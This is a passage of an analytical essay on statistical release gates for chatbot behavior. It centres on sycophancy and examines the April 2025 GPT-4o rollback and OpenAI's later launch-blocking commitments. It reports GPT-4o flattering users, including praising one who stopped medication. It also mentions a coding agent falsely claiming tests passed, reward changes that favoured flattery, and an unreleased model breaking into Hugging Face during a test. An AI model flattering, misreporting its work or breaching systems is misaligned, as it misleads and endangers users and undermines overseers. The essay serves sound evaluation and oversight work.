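Studies of language models use very different margins. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares methods for automated decisions, uses two points, the smallest margin its paired comparisons could support, and advises a smaller one where a wrong action could have serious consequences. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses five points to test whether eight leading models are equivalent, meaning that none is better or worse than another by more than the margin. It calls five points negligible because the gap between these models and the next group is at least 30 points. It also repeats the tests at three and seven points, which is useful when nobody can prove that a margin is right. *NOLLI* uses ten points. A margin that wide would let a chatbot's rate of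 flattery rise from 10% to nearly 20%.

A small change in the margin can also decide the result. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether programming models still work after engineers store their numbers less precisely to save memory. The margin is three points, about 16 of 542 tasks, which is less than the smallest gain from moving from a 3-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one. One compressed version passed easily at 3 billion parameters but narrowly failed at 1.5 billion and 7 billion, so an automatic gate would have blocked both over p-values of 0.051 against a threshold of 0.05.

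These studies mostly measure whether a model gets things right, and a company would have more trouble defending a margin for flattery.

### When a careless test helps the update

Mistakes in a trial usually make it harder to show that a drug works. If patients forget to take their pills, for example, an effective drug looks more like a placebo. In a non-inferiority trial, the same mistakes make the new drug look more like the old one, which helps it pass. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients cross over to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

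The same thing can happen in a release test. If a model judge misses half of all flattery, a rise from 10% to 13% looks like a rise from 5% to 6.5%, and a large enough test with a two-point margin will pass the new version. Prompts that tempt neither version to flatter also shrink the measured difference. A large sample doesn't help with either problem.

Regulators use the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to detect a real difference. E10 recommends checking it, where ethics allow, by giving a third group of patients a placebo. If the established drug does no better than the placebo, the trial can't show that the new drug works. An AI company can do this much more easily by training a model to flatter users and including it in every release test. If the test doesn't show that this model is clearly worse than the current one, a pass for the update means very little. No patient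 has to go without treatment, and the check requires only computing time and grading.

### Small losses across many updates

Five updates that each stay within a two-point margin can together add nearly ten points of flattery. Drug researchers call this drift biocreep. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how each slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard of comparison for the next trial. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about comparing each generation of coronary stents and heart valves only with the one before.

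How fast a chatbot drifts depends on the size of the tests. With 4,730 prompts per version and a starting rate of 10%, an update that adds two points, the full margin, passes 2.5% of the time. An update that adds one point passes about 35% of the time, and one that adds half a point about 67%. A much larger test catches more of the updates just above the margin but also passes more of those just below it. With 100,000 prompts per version, an update that adds 1.5 points passes about 95% of the time.

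The remedy is to compare every candidate with both a fixed reference version and the version now in use. Suppose the reference flatters in 8% of conversations and the limit for both comparisons is an increase of two percentage points. The first update raises the rate to 9.5% and, in a large enough test, passes both. The second raises it to 11%, which passes against the first update because the increase is 1.5 points, but fails against the reference because the increase is three. The company then has to reduce flattery before it can release another update.

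*A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends that researchers testing migraine drugs base their margins partly on the original drug's placebo trials, not only on its results in a later comparison. They still have to assume that the original drug works as well today as it did in those trials, although patients and other treatments may have changed. An AI company doesn't have to assume this, because it can store the reference model and run it again on today's prompts with today's judge. It can also run all its recent versions side by side on one set of prompts. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* similarly tests every treatment duration in a single trial, to avoid biocreep in the search for the shortest one that works.

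The reference version needs replacing occasionally. If a company reduces flattery from 8% to 4%, testing against the old reference would let the rate climb back to nearly 10%. The EMA draft says a safety comparison should usually use the best treatment available. By that reasoning, a company should adopt a new reference after a clear improvement, but not merely because a newer version has passed its tests. An old reference can also become a poor comparison if it lacks tools users now rely on or if its answers are frank but useless.

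### Many gates at once

A company that tests flattery, false statements, honesty about completed work and several kinds of safety may easily have 20 gates. When analysts run 20 tests, they often make each one stricter so that one lucky result doesn't mislead them. This isn't necessary if an update has to pass every gate, because an update that exceeds the margin on flattery must still pass the flattery gate, and its chance of doing so is at most 2.5%, however many other gates there are.

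As with Airbnb's guardrails, requiring an update to pass every gate blocks many harmless updates. If a harmless update has a 90% chance of passing each gate, and the gates are independent, its chance of passing all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The company would block about seven out of eight harmless updates. In practice, some gates' results will be correlated, especially if they test similar behavior, so fewer harmless updates will fail. Even so, a company that sees most of its harmless updates fail will be tempted to rerun failed tests until they pass, which also gives harmful updates more chances to pass.

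Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, who work on A/B tests at Spotify, worked out how to correct for this. The music service recommends that a team launch a change only if it meets four conditions:

1. At least one of the measures the team hoped to improve has improved significantly.
2. Every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test.
3. No measure has become significantly worse.
4. No check on the quality of the experiment, such as the one for sample ratio mismatch, has failed.

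Under the first two conditions, a change needs to succeed on only one success metric. Having more metrics makes a success by chance more likely, so Spotify divides alpha by the number of success metrics. It leaves alpha unchanged for the guardrails but makes those tests more powerful. If β is the acceptable risk of rejecting a good change and there are G guardrails, the risk must be at most β/(G + 1) for each guardrail and for the success metrics. With no success metrics, the limit is β/G.

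For 20 gates to have an overall power of 90%, each gate needs 99.5% power. The earlier formula for separate sets of prompts then gives about 9,260 prompts per version for each gate, instead of 4,730. The company can therefore make 20 hard limits workable by roughly doubling each test, which seems affordable if a model does the grading but much less so if people do.

The third and fourth conditions add another source of false alarms, because a harmless change will sometimes look significantly worse by chance. If α₋ is the total risk of false alarms allowed for these checks, the permitted risk for each of the other tests becomes

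β* = (β − α₋) / [(1 − α₋)(G + 1)]

With β at 10%, α₋ at 5% and 20 guardrails, β* is about 0.25%, and each gate needs about 10,200 prompts per version. If α₋ is at least as large as β, the correction can't guarantee the intended power at any sample size.

Spotify applies the third condition to guardrail metrics too, so the rule recommends against launching if a large test shows that a loss is real, even when the loss is well within the margin. The update that raised flattery from 10% to 10.5% on 100,000 prompts would pass the second condition and probably fail the third. This helps a company that wants no behavior to get measurably worse. A company that chose a two-point margin because it thought small losses were acceptable would have to drop the third condition for that behavior. Otherwise, it would tolerate those losses only when its tests were too small to detect them.

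## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people so heavily. OpenAI could not have set a margin for flattery because it had no release test for it.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. It expected a fairly subtle change and published little about it. Chief executive Sam Altman posted on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality", according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

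Users began complaining over the weekend. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a more alarming exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly. When the journalist Sharon Goldman asked for comments on an outline, ChatGPT called her material "a game-changer". In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), she admits that she enjoyed the praise until she wondered whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

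By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. The old prompt included the words "Try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told the model to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, at first blamed the old prompt. Willison (2025), who published both prompts side by side, later added that OpenAI had ruled out the "vibe" phrase as the cause and had meant the new prompt only as a stopgap.

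The fault was in the model itself, so OpenAI had to replace it. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28. This took about 24 hours, partly because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. By late Tuesday everyone was using the older model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

### How the flattery got in

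The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal in training, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how testing each change separately can miss this. Suppose a frank answer earns 0.30 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.12. With any one change, the frank answer still leads by 0.18 and training favors it, but with all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06 and training favors that instead.

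One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI defended the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects, however, that a thumbs-up often rewards answers that keep people engaged. He thinks OpenAI probably trained a separate model to predict the clicks and used the predictions as a reward. When training combines several rewards, he argues, the model improves on whichever is easiest to raise, and praising a user is presumably easier than giving a better answer.

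Thumbs data has another weakness. In a comment that Lambert quotes, the researcher John Schulman wrote that sycophancy probably results when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer. The man with the knitted phone covers is a poor judge of a reply about his own business plan because, unlike a stranger, he has a reason to prefer the flattering version.

It isn't clear how new this use of thumbs feedback was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be training on it in this way for the first time, after collecting it for years. But in its first post on the incident, on April 29, OpenAI had described the feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so perhaps only the separate reward signal was new.

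Employees gave the Times a simpler account than OpenAI's, saying that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but the company did not publish results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal mattered. OpenAI found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Lambert points out that memory is very hard to test before release because testers would have to invent users with realistic histories.

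### What the checks found

Lambert estimates that OpenAI's review covered something like hundreds of separate signals. The table summarizes what the company reported about each kind of check.

| Check | Result for the April update | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those of behavior | They were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
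| Safety evaluations | No failure reported | They mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide |
| Hallucination and deception tests | No scores reported | OpenAI used them more to track progress than to block launches |
| Expert testing | Some testers said the behavior "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version | The measures could not separate flattery from a better answer |

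OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and had written in its Model Spec that the model should not be sycophantic. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

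OpenAI could easily have found a starting point for the missing test. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and Georgetown Law lists two sets of test questions that anyone can download, though these might not have matched how people talk to ChatGPT about their lives. The blog post *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* recommends a test for every rule in the Model Spec that a model might plausibly break. Companies that have written down how their models should behave can take most of their list of tests from that document.

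### The decision to launch

OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' unease, citing the positive response from users in the A/B test. A week later, OpenAI wrote that this was "the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed a problem its other measures missed.

Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. Lambert was more sympathetic. He wrote that AI researchers spend their careers improving measured scores, and that when they have so many measurements, they can easily believe nothing important is missing.

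For the Times investigation, published in November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously. Engineers had made many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes, and the company A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. The reporters give no figures for either effect, so an outsider can't judge how much OpenAI would have given up by holding HH back.

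In its review, OpenAI explains the launch only by saying that users liked the model. Return visits may have mattered more than this explanation suggests. The rate of return visits had become an important measure by April, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Times that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

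Lambert, writing six months earlier, had rejected the idea that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. People who train model behavior at AI companies had told him they weren't thinking about user retention. Both accounts could be true. The engineers may have trained each version to give better answers, and the company may then have picked the one that brought people back most often. If flattery brings people back, that choice favors the most flattering version, even though nobody set out to make one.

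The two accounts of what testers reported are harder to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But the Times reported that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

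The team may have discussed the problem on Slack without recording it as a formal test result. OpenAI's statement would then be literally correct but still misleading, because some employees would have identified the fault before launch, and the company's main problem would have been that identifying it was not enough to stop the release. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who had authorized the release and what threshold the update had to meet. Neither the Times nor OpenAI's posts named the person who gave final approval.

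### What would have stopped it

If failing the hallucination or deception tests had blocked the launch, the outcome would probably have been the same. A reply that a soggy cereal café "has potential" contains no factual claim that a grader can check, and it doesn't misreport anything the model did. OpenAI has not said that either score got worse.

Guardrails on the A/B test's own measures would have let HH through as well, because preference and return visits both went up. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people while the complaints came in. But software that halts a rollout when ratings or visits fall would probably not have halted this one, since people had already liked the model in the small A/B trial. The problem became clear only after a weekend of public use and complaints from what the Times calls OpenAI's most vocal users.

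A blocking test for sycophancy would very likely have stopped the update. Suppose HH had raised the rate of flattery from 10% to 20%. With 500 prompts per version, even the lax rule that blocks an update only for a statistically significant increase would have blocked HH about 99% of the time. To detect a change that large, OpenAI would have needed prompts likely to elicit flattery, but not a huge test or a carefully chosen margin.

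The size of the change is less certain. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, asked what sycophancy tests would have shown had the company run them. Users noticed the flattery within a couple of days without looking for it, which suggests that even a rough test would have found it. Subtler flattery would be harder to catch. Adler warned Goldman that training a model not to flatter might only teach it to avoid flattery that people would notice.

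But OpenAI had no such test, so only an expert veto could have stopped HH on the evidence available at the time. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* argues for such a veto. If the testers collectively think something is off, whoever wants to launch would have to persuade them to approve. At a minimum, the company should not launch until it knows why the model seems wrong.

Whether the testers would have used a veto depends on which account of their concerns is right. If a few of them felt that the tone was slightly off, as OpenAI's review suggests, they might well have let the update launch. A veto seems much more likely if the team had already opened a channel to discuss sycophancy.

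The case against a veto is that testers often find models odd, so a company that blocked every update that struck somebody that way would release very few. Lambert writes that odd models are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. He notes that many programmers found Anthropic's Claude 3.7 worse than its predecessor because it hallucinated and behaved strangely, but its faults were minor compared with those of the GPT-4o update.

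A temporary hold would have had a much smaller downside and would probably have been enough. Within days, OpenAI could have turned the testers' complaint about over-the-top validation into a test by writing a few hundred prompts in which users describe bad plans, running them on HH and on the version in service, and having people compare the answers. If the testers were wrong, the hold would have delayed the launch by perhaps a week.

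Stopping HH would not have rid ChatGPT of flattery, however. OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which it described as "more balanced". But Altman had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI did not go back further because that would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

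The Times reported that ChatGPT kept flattering some users through the spring and summer. A relative limit that compared HH only with GG would have allowed as much flattery as GG already showed. To catch GG's flattery too, OpenAI would have needed a fixed reference version from before the updates Altman complained about.

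## OpenAI's commitment of May 2025

On May 2, 2025, a week after it finished rolling out the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI published a list of changes to how it approves new models. Most importantly, it promised to stop launches over bad behavior, even when users liked the new model.

### What OpenAI promised

In its central promise, OpenAI said it would adjust its safety review to "formally consider behavior issues" as "blocking concerns", and gave hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as examples. It also wrote, "we commit to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals". This commitment would apply even if A/B tests and similar metrics looked good.

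A proxy measurement stands in for something that is hard to measure directly. For example, a company can't easily measure how much flattery harms its users, but it can count how often a model praises a bad business plan. Qualitative signals include the impressions of expert testers. OpenAI had overruled its testers in April, but under the new commitment their impressions can be enough to block a launch.

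Sycophancy isn't one of the four examples, but it presumably falls under personality, and OpenAI said separately that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. OpenAI did not explain "reliability", which could mean that a model gives equally good answers each time someone asks the same question.

OpenAI also promised to approve a model's behavior explicitly before each launch. In April, no behavioral test had failed, so the update could go ahead without anyone approving its behavior. If someone has to approve it, a missing test makes the launch harder to justify, much as a small sample makes it harder to show non-inferiority.

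The other promises were weaker. OpenAI planned an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model before release and comment on it, but only "in some cases". Volunteers can write that a model praises everything they say, which they can't convey with a thumbs-up. They might well have caught the flattery in the April update, since ordinary users noticed it within a weekend. But people who volunteer to test a chatbot probably differ from those who ask it for marriage advice.

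OpenAI said it would give spot checks and hands-on testing more weight in the final decision. It also said it would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests "quickly", but gave no date. It already had extensive tests for areas such as privacy and forbidden content, and planned to test more of the Model Spec. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain each one's known limitations so that users could "understand the good and the bad".

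### What the promise leaves open

OpenAI could keep its promise to "formally consider" behavioral problems and still break its promise to "commit to blocking" launches over them. Suppose an update raises the share of false claims from 4% to 6%, and the reviewers discuss the increase, record it and release the update because it writes much better code. They have kept the first promise. Whether they have broken the second depends on whether an increase of two percentage points was enough to require a block. OpenAI described the kinds of evidence that can justify a block, but set no threshold for how bad the evidence has to be.

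The stricter reading seems closer to what OpenAI meant. Later in the same post, it wrote that it needed to treat behavior issues "as launch-blocking like we do other safety risks". But a company that wanted to weigh behavior against other gains could still interpret the wording as allowing that.

OpenAI also referred to "issues" rather than regressions and didn't name an earlier model as a baseline. Its commitment is therefore consistent with either a fixed limit or one set relative to an earlier model.

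OpenAI also did not say who decides whether to block a launch. Unlike a numerical limit, a qualitative signal can't work without a named judge. If two testers out of ten find a model too eager to please, someone has to decide whether that is a warning or a difference in taste. An executive responsible for ChatGPT's growth may well decide differently from the people who wrote the Model Spec. The commitment has no rule for overrides either, so it is unclear who could release a model over the testers' objections, on what grounds, and whether they would have to record their reasons.

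OpenAI did not promise to tell anyone when it blocks a launch. Suppose it releases ten updates in a year and announces no blocks. All ten may have passed easily, engineers may have had to fix three before release, or executives may have released three despite objections. OpenAI's promise to publish known limitations might expose the last case, but outsiders could not tell the first two apart.

Some of this vagueness is reasonable. OpenAI wrote the commitment within days of the rollback and had no release test for sycophancy, so any threshold would have been a guess. A strict numerical rule could also have left less room for the testers' judgment. That doesn't excuse the other gaps, because a company can name a decision-maker and require written reasons for an override even if it can't measure the behavior.

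### The framework for severe risks

OpenAI had already written such rules for severe risks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it revised nine days before the GPT-4o rollout began, covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research.

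Each area has a High threshold and a Critical one above it. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI may not release a model at that level until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

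OpenAI first runs automated tests, for which it has set warning scores in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The panel then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or the chief executive's delegate.

| | Severe risks (*Preparedness Framework*) | Behavior (commitment of May 2025) |
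|---|---|---|
| Reason to act | The model reaches a defined High or Critical level | Proxy measurements or qualitative signals, with no defined level |
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group | Expert testers, with no formal role |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | No named person or group |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board of directors | No named person or group |
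| What OpenAI publishes | For major releases, its tests, their results and its reasons for releasing the model | Known limitations of each update |

The framework lets the chief executive accept remaining risks and act without the panel. It also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. These exceptions are generous, but an outsider can at least check whether OpenAI has stayed within them.

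In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Anyone could compare that announcement with the published definition of Critical, but there is no published definition of when a model's flattery is serious enough to block its launch.

Written rules don't guarantee that a company keeps to its plans, however. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but it apparently didn't finish in time. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. By late October, a second model had reached Critical, and Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1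 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) was still citing the April 2025 version.

Companies also have more ways to manage dangerous capabilities than bad behavior. A company can release a model that can attack computers if it trains the model to refuse such requests, monitors its use, or gives full access only to people it trusts. Flattery occurs in ordinary answers to ordinary users, so the company mostly has to change the model itself.

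OpenAI says that the framework's reports on capabilities and safeguards resemble those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and that its criteria for choosing which risks to track drew partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework. NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models* compares Anthropic's "constitution", a written guide to its models' behavior, to OpenAI's Model Spec. Such documents describe how a model should behave, but a company still needs a separate rule for how far a model can fall short and still be released.

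### Behaviors that neither document names as blockers

OpenAI tracks a risk under the *Preparedness Framework* only if the potential harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is new if people couldn't already cause it with existing tools. Flattery would probably fail the last criterion even if it hurt many people, because the damage builds up slowly and OpenAI can withdraw the model.

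OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying it didn't meet the criteria. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those measures mostly deal with people who use a chatbot to manipulate others, and they help less if the chatbot itself talks a user into something during an ordinary conversation.

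The framework addresses deception mainly because a deceptive model could undermine safeguards. One passage lists "lying to the user to appease them" as evidence that a model doesn't reliably follow instructions, but this evidence counts only where OpenAI relies on the model following instructions to prevent a severe harm. If a coding agent falsely reports that all tests passed, only the May commitment clearly makes that a reason to block its release.

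Neither document lists persuasion or emotional reliance as a reason to block a launch. Emotional reliance means that a user becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. OpenAI's list of behaviors begins with "such as", so the company could include both, but it didn't have to. The framework also covers incremental updates only if their capabilities increase unexpectedly and significantly. The April GPT-4o update changed the model's manner much more than its abilities, so the framework probably would not have covered it.

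In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a third document that overlaps with these, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of OpenAI's own approach, although the *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

### What changed afterward

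OpenAI soon began reporting more about its models' behavior. It set up a public web page for safety results, including hallucination rates, and said it would update the page periodically. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes the company as saying it uses these results internally as "one part of our decision-making" about safety and deployment. That could describe a test that can block a launch or a score that executives weigh against others. The system card for GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, listed reduced sycophancy among OpenAI's main advances.

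OpenAI announced the clearest addition to the tests on October 27, 2025. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it said that baseline safety testing for future models would include emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania. The testing already covered suicide and self-harm. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing good responses, rating the model's answers or advising on what it should do.

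In May, OpenAI had described its safety evaluations as blocking, so these additions may also be able to stop a launch. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the company scored the latest GPT-5 at 97% and the previous version at 50%. It gave no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether a later update that scored 90% would be blocked.

In the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported results from deliberately difficult offline tests alongside early measurements of how common each problem was in real use. Each type of measurement can reveal something the other misses, but a company can also use a good real-use result to discount a bad offline one, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026.

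OpenAI has also published safety reports for smaller updates, though in May 2025 it said it produced system cards for "big new launches". That October, it published an addendum comparing two versions of the same default model, 24 days after the newer one entered service. By October 2026, OpenAI was publishing its reports sooner. It published the card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna on October 7, the day Luna reached ChatGPT, and the addendum for Luna's next update on the day of that update.

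That addendum shows that the promise to disclose limitations can reveal regressions, though not always in detail. According to Infobae, it reported that Luna's score on OpenAI's mental health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's standard error was similar, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. But OpenAI showed the increase in factual errors only in a chart, without exact figures. Its announcement also gave no comparative results for the reduction in flattery, one of the update's main selling points, so users had to take that improvement largely on trust.

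The reports for larger models have separate headings for two of the four behaviors OpenAI listed in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on hallucinations and on deceptive interactions with users, as does the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Astra's sections on safety, health and alignment have no heading for sycophancy, though the simulated mental health conversations may test for some of it.

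In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec, its standard for model behavior, around five values, including honesty and care, and said that its current models didn't yet fully reflect the new version, as NDTV reported. Someone therefore still has to decide which shortcomings are serious enough to block a launch, because if all of them were, OpenAI would have had to withdraw its existing models.

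Some newer checks come well before launch. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out protections for research, internal use and public release. These checks mainly target models that escape control or help attackers, but requiring developers to document a model's behavior during training could also expose flattery earlier.

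ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, will review the alignment evaluations OpenAI runs after post-training and look for gaps. A reviewer with that job in April 2025 might have noticed that a sycophancy test was missing. As ITPro describes the arrangement, OpenAI still decides whether to launch.

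## Hard limits or weighted tradeoffs

OpenAI's May 2025 commitment mixes weighing and blocking, two ways of deciding on a launch. It put its promise to block launches under a heading about "weighing both quantitative and qualitative signals".

Let G be the gain from an update and H the harm, both in percentage points. Under a weighted rule, the company chooses a weight λ, the number of points of gain it requires for each point of harm, and launches if

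G − λH > 0

Under a hard limit, it chooses the largest harm it will accept, c, and launches only if

H ≤ c

whatever the value of G.

Suppose an update raises user satisfaction by 3 points and sycophancy by 4. With λ = 0.5, the sum is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the company launches the update. With λ = 1, the sum is −1, so the company holds it. The decision changes at λ = 0.75. With a two-point limit on increases in sycophancy, the company holds the update even if satisfaction rises by 30 points. The table adds two other invented updates.

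| Gain | Harm | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Two-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Launch | Hold | Hold |
| 10 | 2.1 | Launch | Launch | Hold |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | Hold | Hold | Launch |

### The price hidden in a limit

The table treats each update as finished, but engineers can usually adjust one. For example, they can train less on user feedback, which reduces both the gain and the flattery. Suppose the largest gain they can get by adding H points of flattery is

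G(H) = 1.25H − H²/8

Two points of flattery then bring a gain of 2, and four points bring a gain of 3. Each extra point adds less than the one before, and beyond five points, more flattery reduces the gain.

With a two-point limit, the engineers will build the version with H = 2. The shadow price of the limit is the extra gain they could get, per point of flattery, if the company loosened it slightly. It equals the slope of G at the limit:

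λ* = 1.25 − 2/4 = 0.75

A company with no limit and a weight of 0.75 would choose the same version, because G(H) − 0.75H is highest at H = 2. Mathematicians call this weight, λ*, a Lagrange multiplier. A team that refuses to trade flattery against satisfaction has therefore still given flattery a weight, which it can calculate.

The two rules give different results when circumstances change. Suppose a new training method doubles the gain at every level of flattery. The company with the two-point limit still adds two points of flattery, and its shadow price rises to 1.5. The company with a weight of 0.75 now does best by adding 3.5 points. So a limit keeps the harm fixed and lets the shadow price vary, while a weight does the opposite.

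The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches for pollution and similar problems in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). He showed that when a regulator is unsure of the costs, a limit works better if each extra unit of pollution does much more harm than the last, and a price works better if the harm grows steadily. Nobody has measured how the harm from flattery grows. A limit makes more sense if a slightly more flattering model is only irritating but a much more flattering one encourages delusions.

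### The case for a hard limit

A weight is easy to change under commercial pressure. In the main example, a team that wants to launch only has to persuade its colleagues that a point of sycophancy matters 0.7 times as much as a point of satisfaction instead of 0.8 times. No experiment can settle that argument. Weights can also shift without anyone arguing for it, as when OpenAI's new reward signal weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Executives can change a limit too, but if the company has written it down, they have to change it openly.

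Companies also tend to measure gains better than harms, since ratings are easier to collect than graded conversations. Even so, the measured gain is often too high, because companies pick the best-scoring of several versions and measurement error usually inflates the top score. If five versions are equally good and the typical measurement error is one point, the best-scoring one will appear about 1.2 points better than it is. Under a hard limit, this error can't get a harmful update launched, because the decision doesn't depend on the gain.

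But a limit doesn't protect against errors in measuring harm, such as a model judge that misses half of all flattery.

A weighted sum can also hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose an update slightly pleases all of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI had in April 2025, but persuades one in 10,000 of them, or 50,000 people, to do something disastrous, such as stopping necessary medication. If the company adds up benefits and harms, it will launch the update unless it counts each disaster as at least 10,000 times as bad as each small improvement is good.

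The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to adding up benefits and harms across people in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people live separate lives, so a benefit to one person doesn't compensate another who is harmed to provide it. He proposed treating rights as side constraints, which restrict what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, instead of counting violations as one more harm to be weighed.

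Nozick's argument suits deception better than flattery. Someone whose coding agent falsely reports that all tests passed never agreed to be misled so that other people could have a faster agent, whereas many people enjoy flattery and some ask for it. A limit on the average rate of flattery also isn't really a side constraint, since it allows some flattering answers no matter who receives them. To protect the 50,000, the company would need a separate limit on dangerous answers, such as those that praise a user for stopping medication.

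Outsiders can check a fixed limit much more easily than a weighted tradeoff. If a company publishes a two-point limit and its system card shows a four-point rise, anyone can see that it broke its rule. If the company says only that it weighed the rise against the benefits, an outsider would need to know the benefits, the weight and how the company measured both to check that decision.

### The case against

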